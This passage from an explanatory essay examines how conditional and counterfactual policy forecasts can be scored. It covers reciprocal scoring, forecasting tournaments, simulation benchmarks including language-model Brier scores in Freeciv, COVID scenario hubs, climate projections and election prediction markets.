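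A newer proposal lets information arrive without naming the confounders in advance. Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday* (2026), suggests a second set of markets in which people bet today on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. In his example, there is a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil before an American election. Oil would raise later growth under either party and give the Republicans a 90% chance of winning instead of an even one:

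| | Growth under Democrats | Growth under Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| No oil | 5% | 2% |
| Oil | 10% | 7% |
| Conditional price today | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Today's forecast of the price on election eve | 6.25% | 3.25% |

The true difference between the parties is three points in either case. The ordinary conditional prices show less than half of this difference, while the forecasts of the later prices show all of it, because everyone will know about the oil by election eve.

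The method depends on the information becoming public in time. Alexander mentions voters who each know only that their own finances have improved, so the election result is the first public sign of a boom. In the epidemic example, if the department alone knew the severity just before its decision, the later prices would still be 73.6 and 28, and the second set of markets would predict those prices.

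The coin example also shows a weakness in bets on a later price. If B turns out to be the tails coin, traders know that its market will be void, so they lose nothing by leaving its price anywhere below $0.60. Today's fair forecast of B's later price could then be anything from $0.59 to nearly $0.84, and A could still look like the worse coin. Bets on a later price can settle even for the option that nobody tries, but they then pay people for predicting a price that may not be tied to any outcome.

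## Can forecasts of untried policies be scored against other people's forecasts?

When a government rejects a policy, nobody can check a forecast of its effects against an outcome, but a sponsor can still compare it with other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying skilled forecasters to predict what other skilled forecasters will say. They designed this method for questions that nobody will ever be able to settle, such as how many lives a policy would have saved.

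### Two teams that predict each other

A sponsor recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster estimates, for example, how many people an epidemic will kill as things stand, and how many it would kill if the government imposed a mask mandate immediately and nothing else changed at first. For each estimate, she loses money in proportion to the squared distance between her answer and the other team's median. If that median is 250,000 deaths, an answer of 270,000 costs her four times as much as an answer of 260,000. The difference between the estimates with and without the mandate is the mandate's estimated effect.

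The sponsor can pay everyone within days, whatever the government does, so forecasters can't raise their pay by steering the decision. They also don't need to consider what a mandate would reveal about how severe the epidemic is, because the question is about imposing one now. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast "as things stand" allows for some chance of a mandate anyway, so the gap isn't quite the difference between having a mandate and never having one.

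### What the teams might agree on

Accuracy is a natural thing for people who can't talk to each other to coordinate on, provided that each expects the others to aim for it, but they can also coordinate on something else. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If they all do the modeling, none of them gains by changing their own answer, but the same is true if they all answer zero.

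Suppose that Anna always does the modeling, and that Bob and Charlie know somebody does. The three can then match only at 500 million, so Bob and Charlie have to do the work too if they want the prize. Karger and colleagues say this would hold even with a million forecasters. Their claim depends on the rule that every answer must match. In the version they recommend, the target is the other team's median, which one conscientious person can't move. If eleven of the twelve people on each team answer zero, the median is zero whatever the twelfth says. Forecasters therefore need to believe that most of the other team will do the work, which is why the choice of people matters so much.

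Even hard-working forecasters may have a reason to hide what they learn. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check. In one, two players earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Waggoner and Chen proved in 2014 that rewards for matching answers can, at best, elicit what everyone already knows.

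The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose every forecaster has read a published estimate that a mandate would save 20,000 lives, and each has also made an equally reliable independent estimate. One forecaster's own estimate is 40,000, so she believes the true number is about 30,000 and expects the others' own estimates to center there too. But they will also give half the weight to the published figure, so she expects their honest answers to center on 25,000. To maximize her payment, she should report 25,000 as well. If she expects them to make the same adjustment, she should report 22,500, and so on down to 20,000, where the reports no longer reflect the forecasters' own estimates at all. If they all care about the truth as much as about the prize, she should report about 26,700.

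Karger and colleagues have a formal model in which honest reporting is best, but the model's forecasters have no published figure to fall back on. In practice, they propose using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%, but this rises to 36% if each person's chance is 2%. Karger and colleagues also suggest keeping the teams anonymous, or scoring each forecaster against several teams, to stop friends on opposite teams from agreeing on numbers in advance.

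*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying nearly all forecasters according to the market's final forecast instead. Forecasters report one after another, and the market stops at random. The last forecaster has seen the earlier reports, so she knows more than the people scored against her. A forecaster who reports 30,000 can expect later forecasters to take her evidence into account. If they are honest, she should expect their forecasts to equal her own on average, so she has no reason to move toward the published figure. This depends on the last forecaster being honest, although no outcome will ever test her forecast.

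### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tried the incentive on ten questions about June 30, including new COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Central Park and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and kept 1,284 after excluding people who rushed or failed basic checks. For each question, participants gave a middle estimate and four other numbers to show how uncertain they were.

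Everyone earned $5. One group competed for five $100 prizes by trying to get closest to the actual results. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to get closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, people whose accuracy had put them in the top 2% in earlier tournaments. In a control group, the researchers awarded the prizes by lottery. The table shows the median participant's error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better:

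| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error of all five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Rewarded for matching the results | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the middle estimate, the two rewarded groups did almost equally well, and both did clearly better than the control group. But each figure had a standard error of about 0.05, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a loss of half the benefit.

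The last column is a poor measure, though it seems to favor rewards for matching the results. It adds up the squared distances between the result and each of the five numbers, so forecasters do best by giving the same number five times, however uncertain they are. The group rewarded for matching the results often gave narrower ranges. For new cases in India, its typical range was about 74,000 to 158,000, compared with 65,000 to 197,000 for the group trying to match superforecasters. The first group's lower error may therefore reflect more confidence rather than better forecasts.

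A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters were competing to match the actual results, and the researchers told participants that the best way to match the superforecasters was to be as accurate as possible. As Lehmann points out, this differs from the original idea of two groups predicting each other, and participants may simply have treated the superforecasters as a stand-in for the truth. The experiment shows that people will make an effort to match a panel they trust, but not that two teams stay accurate when neither is rewarded for matching reality.

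### Thirteen answers to an epidemic

Karger and colleagues had already used the two-team version in August 2020. They recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records and gave them two weeks to estimate American deaths from COVID-19 with and without eleven national policies and two combinations of them. These were the median estimates of the deaths each would prevent in 2020:

| Policy | Deaths prevented |
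|---|---|
| Mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 |
| School closures, vaccine prize and contact tracing together | 20,000 |
| Free masks for everyone | 16,500 |
| School closures | 15,000 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
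| Closing public colleges and universities | 10,000 |
| One million contact tracers | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests that another team of the same kind would produce much the same list. The agreement is weak evidence that the list is right, because the teams earned money for agreeing and could read the same epidemiological models and news. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) makes a similar point about comparing forecasts with published research. Alexander had looked into the question himself and judged one paper clearly the best. He wouldn't be too impressed if forecasters' answers matched that paper, because they might also have picked it and simply reported its results.

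The forecasts of total deaths as things stood could be checked against what happened, and they were too low. For 2020, the median forecast was about 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths and typically saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Forecasters can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still rank policies correctly. But if a mandate prevents a fixed share of deaths, it saves more lives in a worse epidemic, so the estimated benefits were probably too low as well.

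Later studies of the policies give mixed support to the forecasts. Karger and colleagues cite research on 114 European regions that also found little benefit from banning only large gatherings, and more benefit from strict mask rules than from closing schools and universities. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters rated as the best single policy. The researchers reply that the order in their question was stricter than most real American ones. That may be true, but agreement with later studies shouldn't count for much if any disagreement can be explained by differences in definition.

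In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes deviated from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven of the 19 also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. This was easy to do because the forecasting platform displayed their team's median. Relying on the median also makes the agreement between the teams harder to interpret, since forecasters who follow it add no independent judgment.

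### From epidemics to existential risks

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose using the method to compare ways of preventing disasters that could wipe out humanity. Two teams would estimate the chance of a disaster with and without each policy, assuming it was implemented immediately, and would predict each other's estimates. The paper uses the term "intersubjective measures" for scores based on predicting other people's judgments, and treats them as a "silver standard" for questions that can't be scored against reality.

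The result for each policy is the number of percentage points by which it lowers the risk, so halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 counts a hundred times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000. Decision makers could then divide this number by the policy's cost, though the policy that lowers risk most per dollar isn't always the best choice. A $1 million policy that lowers a risk by one point does more per dollar than a $100 million policy that lowers it by two points, but someone with $100 million to spend on a single policy should prefer the second.

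Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that the teams may converge on a shared misconception, which is a worse problem for policies than for ordinary forecasts because nobody will ever see an outcome that reveals it. They would give the teams the best forecasts and explanations from earlier tournaments whose questions can be scored. They suggest that an official who could otherwise lower a 10% risk by 2 percentage points could lower it by 2.4 with the help of the exercise, but they say this number is a guess.

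The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected intersubjective forecasts on a larger scale. Its 169 experts and superforecasters gave their own forecasts and predicted what others would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the 20% of participants who predicted others' forecasts best with the 20% who predicted them worst. Among superforecasters, the best predictors put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. One interpretation is that people who understand their opponents' arguments worry less.

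A less flattering explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Someone who does this will predict the crowd well if her opinion is typical and badly if it is unusual, whether or not it is right. An intersubjective score therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who is wrong about a danger from one who is alone in noticing it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found such a pattern in the same tournament, where the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-run risks.

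Forecasters' records on short-run questions haven't settled who is right about the long run either. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, reviewed the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* (2025) reports almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risks. Forecasters with a good general record can still be a poor target for reciprocal scoring. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts in the field. A forecaster rewarded for matching the superforecasters would have earned more by giving similarly low probabilities than by giving more accurate ones.

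The evidence is better for questions that eventually get an answer. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that forecasters' similarity to their peers can identify the skilled ones before any question resolves. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on unlikely events, in which scoring people against a combination of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against outcomes. In a 2018 study of Australian box-office revenues, participants rewarded for guessing close to the median guess did better than chance, but the same people were much more accurate on other films when the researchers scored them against actual revenues. Those films may just have been easier to predict. Lehmann calls the results for reciprocal scoring very promising, but considers the evidence for this whole family of methods too "sparse and weak" to recommend them for policy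 yet.

### When a prediction of opinions looks like a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts, and in 2025 it misreported one of the panel's results. The institute had asked what percentage of the panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

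*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Practically all of them will agree by then, so a forecaster who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, and one who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%. Those answers are best if the penalty is the size of the error. If the penalty is the squared error, the best answers are about 51% and 49%.

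When people may still disagree after the event, even the squared penalty doesn't recover the probability. Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if she would call it rapid herself, and 10% to choose it if she wouldn't. Her best answer under the squared penalty is

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%.

If the penalty is the size of the error, her best answer is 10%. Neither is the 25% that a reader wants to know.

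One of the report's authors defended the question by citing reciprocal scoring, since asking about the panel's opinions let the institute reward accuracy. But by early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

Reciprocal scoring of policies can lead to the same mistake. If a forecaster thinks a mandate would save 40,000 lives but expects the other team to say 20,000, she expects to earn the most by reporting 20,000, and a minister may take this for her own estimate. The sponsor can reduce the confusion by asking for both numbers, as the organizers of the 2022 tournament did. It can reward only her prediction of the other team's forecast, so it has to trust her to report her own estimate honestly, but a gap between the two numbers would at least show that she thinks the other team is wrong.

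## Can counterfactual forecasts be tested where history can be rerun or adjusted?

Two teams that predict each other's answers can agree on a wrong one, and if the government rejects the policy, no outcome will reveal the mistake. In a few settings, researchers can get the missing outcome or something close to it. They can run a simulated world twice with different policies, or run a trial that gives two policies to similar groups of people. They can also wait to see which conditions occur, then score the forecast that assumed similar ones.

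None of these tests shows what would have happened if a central bank had chosen a different interest rate. They are useful for policy only if accuracy in one setting is a sign of accuracy in another. In *Counterfactual History*, Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who studies forecasting, asks his audience to imagine superforecasters who made predictions before the invasion of Iraq, some of whom foresaw the sectarian conflict that followed. He asks whether we should also trust those people more about what would have happened without an invasion, and thinks the inference isn't meaningless. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replies that it depends on whether the two predictions require the same knowledge. Someone who understood Washington well enough to foresee the invasion might know little about Iraqi politics.

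### Running the same world twice

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, tested counterfactual forecasts in its FOCUS program by having hundreds of people forecast how events in complex simulations would have gone if something had been different. When analysts review a failure, they may conclude that a different method would have prevented it. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on how often such conclusions are right or which ways of reaching them work best.

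Tetlock, who took part, explains in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* why one of the simulations was the strategy game Civilization 5. Forecasters might have to say whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. Like real history, the game is complicated, depends on chance, and can take a very different course after a small early event. But in the game, the organizers can find out what would have happened if events had gone differently.

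The research teams published few results. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes one team's work with five other simulations, including the board game Stratego and the cooperative card game Hanabi. Participants trained for an hour on one simulation and for three hours on an analysis method called IMPACT. They then worked in groups of three for 12 hours over six days, answering 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios. IMPACT's steps were to study what had actually happened, draw a causal model with at least five factors, make a forecast, discuss disagreements and revise the forecast.

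Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining the three people's answers. Including each person's earlier forecasts as well as the final ones worked best, improving the score by 0.0066 over a plain average. Giving more weight to people who were confident in themselves improved it by only 0.0009, and giving more weight to people whose teammates were confident in them made it worse by 0.0034. These differences are tiny if the score runs from zero to one or two, as most scores for probabilities do. The comparison also had no control group working without IMPACT, so it can't show whether IMPACT itself helped.

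Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about the factual outcomes made the counterfactual forecasts slightly worse, by 0.0019. This is only weak evidence on Tetlock's question about Iraq, since the difference is small and participants could study the factual history before answering. But it doesn't support the idea that the people who are most accurate about what happened will also be most accurate about the counterfactual.

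A second team, led by Charles River Analytics, had funding of up to $4.5 million. McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, report that they adapted their five-stage process to five sets of counterfactual challenges. This shows that the process is flexible, but not that it improves accuracy. IARPA says in its summary that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but gives no figures. So one of the few large attempts to measure skill at counterfactual forecasting has left almost no public evidence about how skilled people are or which methods make them better.

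*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a newer project that reports more numbers, mostly about AI models. It uses Freeciv, a free game modeled on the Civilization series. A forecaster reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilization called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To test forecasts of a policy, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and let the altered copy run. In one test, they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.

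Even without any change, the forecasts were poor. Nine language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the models did worse than that on the most distant questions. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so misreading wasn't the main problem. Newer models may do better. Ten people who tried 24 questions about quantities did about as well as someone who treated every range of answers as equally likely.

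Every model gained on average when told about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. Lee and colleagues also checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 was just reacting to the word "if". A condition that changed nothing left its Brier score almost the same, at 0.165 against 0.169, while the real condition about the republic raised it to 0.360. That suggests the model was responding to the content of the condition. However, a higher Brier score is worse, so this check doesn't show that the forecasts moved in the right direction.

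Rerunning a game once gives a noisy measure of a policy's effect. Suppose adopting a republic raises the chance that Komi will have more than 25 cities from 40% to 50%. If random events are independent in the two runs, the policy will appear to help in 30% of pairs of runs, appear to hurt in 20%, and appear to make no difference in the other 50%. Lee and colleagues suggest running each world many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. With 1,000 runs of each version, a difference of ten percentage points would be clear.

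Skill at forecasting Freeciv may not carry over to real policies. Tetlock calls the step from simulated worlds to the real one a "leap of faith". Across 30 models, rankings on the ordinary Freeciv questions had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on a benchmark of real events. Their correlation with an index of general ability was 0.48, so the first result may only mean that more capable models do better at both. Neither correlation measures skill at forecasting interventions. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas companies and voters may respond to a new policy in ways nobody has seen before.

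FOCUS also differs from policy forecasting in that its participants knew how the original game had turned out. They could infer a lot from this about hidden conditions, such as how aggressive an opponent was. A minister who asks for forecasts before choosing a policy has no such history to work from. Simulations are therefore most useful for comparing methods under identical conditions, and can't be used to determine how accurate a forecast of a particular tax will be.

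### Trying both policies on different people

In a randomized trial, researchers try both options and randomly assign who gets which. The average difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the causal effect. Every forecast made beforehand can be scored against an outcome, and forecasters have no influence on which ones are scored. The trial provides a real control group in place of the imaginary ones that, as Tetlock says in the *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, people invent when they lack data.

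Experts can forecast some of these results fairly well. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts how much effort online workers would put into a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Professors with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate than others. As a group, experts were better than non-experts at estimating effort, but not at ranking the incentives. A decision maker who only wants to know which option is best might therefore gain little from consulting experts instead of non-experts.

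A larger experiment outside the laboratory was harder to predict. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman, Gromet and colleagues tested 54 programs to encourage exercise on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Of the programs, 45% significantly increased gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful one offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Outside judges failed to predict which programs would work best. Many of the programs were variations on similar ideas, which are harder to rank than a strong incentive and a weak one.

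Language models can also forecast experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 participants. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, making them at least as accurate as human forecasts. For unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current models may do better.

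These correlations are impressive, but they don't show that the predicted effects were the right size. A forecaster who doubled every true effect would have a perfect correlation but would mislead anyone comparing benefits with costs. Pooling many experiments may also make the task easier, because a forecaster gets credit for knowing that one topic produces larger effects than another, but a government usually has to compare policies for the same problem, as in the gym study. And all 70 experiments measured survey answers, which are easier to change than behavior.

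Forecasters who do well on trials have at least shown that they can predict causal effects. A good record on elections or oil prices is weaker evidence, because those forecasts require no judgment about what a policy changes. But most trials cover short periods and don't change the rest of society. Suppose a trial finds that a training course helps 500 unemployed people get jobs. Some of those jobs might otherwise have gone to people outside the trial, so training everyone could have a much smaller effect. A forecaster who correctly predicted the trial could still be wrong about the national program. Some policies, such as a national interest rate, can't be tried on only half of a country.

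### Scoring the scenario that came closest

For national policies, researchers often have only one history and a set of projections that made different assumptions about it. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub released 14 rounds of such projections for health officials between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less infectious variant. Four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks, and the Hub combined their projections.

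A projection can miss because the model was wrong or because the scenario didn't happen. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) shows that these two errors can also offset each other. Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions if 70% of people get vaccinated, when the true number at that level would be 12,000. If 75% actually get vaccinated, the extra vaccinations might prevent 1,800 admissions, leaving 10,200. The projection then looks only 200 too low, although the model's error at 70% was 2,000.

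In the evaluation of the Hub, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate the two by scoring only projections whose assumptions were close to reality. They first excluded all weeks after a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant, which removed 20% of the weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept the one or two scenarios that best matched the data on vaccination and variants. Only 31% of the combinations of scenario and week survived. For these, they compared the Hub's combined projections with a naive model that assumed no change, and with forecasts made only four weeks ahead:

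| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results inside the Hub's 95% ranges | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Results inside a typical single model's 95% ranges | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Hub's error as a multiple of the naive model's | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hub's error as a multiple of the four-week forecasts' | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The Hub did much better than the naive model, and combining the teams' projections corrected much of their overconfidence. The Hub did worse than the four-week forecasts, which had the advantage of more recent data. It also missed most increases. When cases, admissions or deaths were rising, its middle projection showed a rise only 24% of the time.

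Selecting scenarios afterwards makes these scores look better than a user could have relied on at the time. Suppose that wrong assumptions and wrong models cause independent errors of equal typical size. Keeping only scenarios with the right assumptions would reduce the typical error by about 30%, although the models would be no better. This selection is reasonable for judging a conditional forecast, which doesn't predict whether its condition will hold. But an ordinary forecast is scored even when something unexpected happens, so the comparison with the Hub isn't equal. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may "tip the scales" in favor of the projections.

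A health department also couldn't have known which weeks the researchers would later exclude. Unexpected variants upset the assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. Those were probably among the weeks when good advice mattered most.

A scenario can match reality on its listed assumptions and still differ in other ways that matter. Two rounds of scenarios covered the actual infectiousness of the Delta variant, yet their projections missed the timing and size of its wave and were the worst of the period. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behavior after a quiet early summer. The scenarios they had selected as closest to reality scored best in only 57% of comparisons, which suggests that some of the other projections were right for the wrong reasons.

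Howerton and colleagues say they did not test the projected differences between scenarios, which matter most for choosing a policy. Projections from two rounds informed the American decision in September 2022 to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages. For that decision, officials needed to compare outcomes with and without the boosters. Suppose a model projects 100,000 admissions with boosters and 130,000 without, and 100,000 occur. The first projection gets a perfect score, but if the true number without boosters would have been 105,000, the model exaggerated the benefit sixfold. Howerton and colleagues also couldn't check the scenarios about measures such as social distancing at all, because they lacked data on what people had done.

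### Estimating the scenarios that didn't happen

Howerton and Lessler now consider scoring only the scenarios closest to what happened a last resort. They prefer to use differences between places. If vaccination varied across the 50 states, a statistical model could estimate how many admissions each state would have had at 70% or 80% coverage, and researchers could score every projection against these estimates. Alternatively, the modelers could rerun their models with each state's actual vaccination rate. The remaining errors would show how the models' accuracy changes with vaccination, including at the levels in the original scenarios.

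Both methods reintroduce confounding, because people may rush to get vaccinated where an outbreak is severe. The statistical model has to correct for this, and a faulty correction may penalize accurate projections. Modelers who rerun old models also know how things turned out and may be tempted to improve the models. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing a simple stand-in for each model in advance, which can later give its projection for any level of vaccination.

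Climate scientists have had more success correcting for what actually happened. Old climate projections assumed a future path of greenhouse gases, and the real path was usually different. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. It compared projected with observed warming, first in total and then per unit of forcing, which is the change in the earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Suppose a model projected 1.0°C of warming from 2 units of forcing, and the world warmed by 0.75°C. The projected warming was a third too high, but if there were only 1.5 units of forcing, the model was right about the warming per unit, 0.5°C.

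Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming directly, and 14 did after this correction. Unlike the Hub's evaluation, the method doesn't need a scenario close to what actually happened, so it can use projections whose assumptions were clearly wrong. It works because global temperature responds to total forcing in a fairly simple, well-understood way. A central bank couldn't correct an old unemployment forecast with one division, because unemployment has no comparable relationship with interest rates.

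Even in climate science, the correction tests only how temperature responds to greenhouse gases, not how emissions respond to a policy. A government needs to know both to forecast how a carbon tax would affect temperature, and the response of companies and consumers to the tax can't be predicted from physics.

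## How have conditional markets performed when nobody acted on them?

Since 1996, traders have bet on how candidates for the American presidency would do if they won their party's nomination. Primary voters chose for their own reasons, so traders had little chance of influencing who was nominated to make a particular bet count. But each party nominates only one person, so most of the forecasts could not be checked against a result.

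### Candidates who might have done better

In February 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, opened a market on the Republican contenders. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) describes the two contracts offered for each contender. If Bob Dole won the nomination, one contract paid a cent for each percentage point of the two-party vote he received, and the other paid a cent for each point the Democrat received. If he lost the nomination, both contracts paid nothing and traders got no refund. Since the two vote shares add up to 100%, the pair paid a dollar if Dole was nominated, so the sum of their prices gave his chance of nomination. Dividing the first price by that sum gave his expected vote share if nominated. For example, prices of 36 and 40 cents implied a 76% chance of nomination and an expected 47%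 of the vote if he was nominated.

Traders exchanged nearly 9,000 contracts in the five weeks before Dole secured the nomination. On average, the prices implied that he would lose to Bill Clinton by 5.2 points, and that other Republicans would win by 0.9. Dole lost by 9.2 points. Berg and Rietz conclude that the party could have used the market to choose a stronger candidate.

The market correctly predicted that Dole would lose, but nobody can check whether another Republican would have done better. The prices for his rivals were also less reliable. By early March, Dole's chance of the nomination was above 90%, so the contracts on everyone else cost only a few cents. A rival with a 3% chance might have had two contracts that should have cost 1.5 cents each. Overpricing one of them by a tenth of a cent would change the rival's predicted margin by about three points, while the same error in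 one of Dole's contracts would change Dole's margin by a tenth of a point. If traders overpaid equally for both contracts on an unlikely nominee, the forecast for that nominee would move toward a tie, and the market did forecast rough ties for Dole's rivals.

Berg and Rietz also argue that Colin Powell, a retired general who decided not to run, would have been a strong candidate. Their evidence is that Clinton's price tended to fall when Powell's chance of entering the contest rose, and jumped on the day Powell withdrew. The jump is fairly good evidence, because the main news that day was about Powell. The tendency of the two prices to move in opposite directions is much weaker evidence, because other news can move both prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) illustrate the problem in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*. Before the 2004 election, bad economic news hurt both the stock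 market and George W. Bush's chances of re-election, so share prices rose and fell with the price of a contract on his winning. Some commentators inferred that his victory would raise share prices by about 20%. On election night, exit polls and then the vote count moved his chances sharply, and the accompanying changes in share prices implied an effect of only 2.5% to 4%.

The Iowa market ran similar contracts on the Democratic contenders in 2004. On January 29, the prices implied that John Kerry would get 50.1% of the two-party vote if he won the nomination, John Edwards 55.4% and Howard Dean 46.0%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn against concluding that the party should have picked Edwards, because he had only a 15% chance of the nomination and a comeback would have shown that he was a better campaigner than people thought. Kerry won the nomination and got about 48.8%.

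Wolfers and Zitzewitz propose estimating what share of the vote Edwards would win if he owed the nomination to luck, such as a scandal that ruined his rival. Suppose a scandal has a 10% chance of happening and would raise Edwards's chance of the nomination from 15% to 50%. A contract that pays his share of the vote if he is the nominee costs 8.25 cents. A second contract, which also requires the scandal, costs 2.575 cents. Dividing that by the 10% chance of a scandal gives 25.75 cents, which is 17.5 cents more than the first contract. The scandal adds 35 percentage points to his chance of the nomination, so his expected share when luck makes him the nominee is 17.5/35, or 50%. If the second contract is overpriced by half a cent, the estimate rises to 64%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge that small pricing errors would matter a great deal.

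Wolfers and Zitzewitz's *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice* (2006) describes another market from 2004. Its prices implied a 91% chance that Bush would win if American forces found Osama bin Laden before the election, compared with 67% overall. Bush won, but nobody had found bin Laden, so the 91% forecast could not be tested.

In 2008, traders could estimate a candidate's "electability" by dividing the price of a contract on winning the presidency by the price of one on winning the nomination. *And still more on electability* (2008), a blog post from late April, cites Intrade prices that implied an electability of 76% for Hillary Clinton and 57.4% for Barack Obama. If each price could have been wrong by a cent, Clinton's electability was between 66% and 87%, and Obama's between 55% and 59%. Errors of that size don't explain the whole gap. But Clinton had only a 17% chance of winning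 the nomination, and the comeback she needed to win it might also have improved her chances in the general election.

Malhotra and Snowberg used the same division in *The 2008 Presidential Primaries through the Lens of Prediction Markets* to study whether a long nomination contest hurts a candidate in the general election, and found little effect. Andy Eggers (2009) objected in *Studying the 2008 primaries with prediction markets* that traders learned little from most primaries about how much longer the contest would last. The votes in Ohio and Texas were an exception, and Obama's electability fell by three points. But those votes also gave traders new information about his chances of winning Ohio in November.

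The forecasts for later elections had the same gaps. Schneider (2015), in *Presidential betting market odds and electabilities*, calculated that Clinton had a 57% to 58% chance of becoming president if she won the nomination. Hassett and Hartley (2016), in *Statistically measuring 2016 presidential candidate electability*, found that Jeb Bush and Marco Rubio were the most electable Republicans, and thought Clinton's high electability reflected a fear that Republicans would nominate someone with little chance of winning. Republicans nominated Donald Trump, who beat Clinton.

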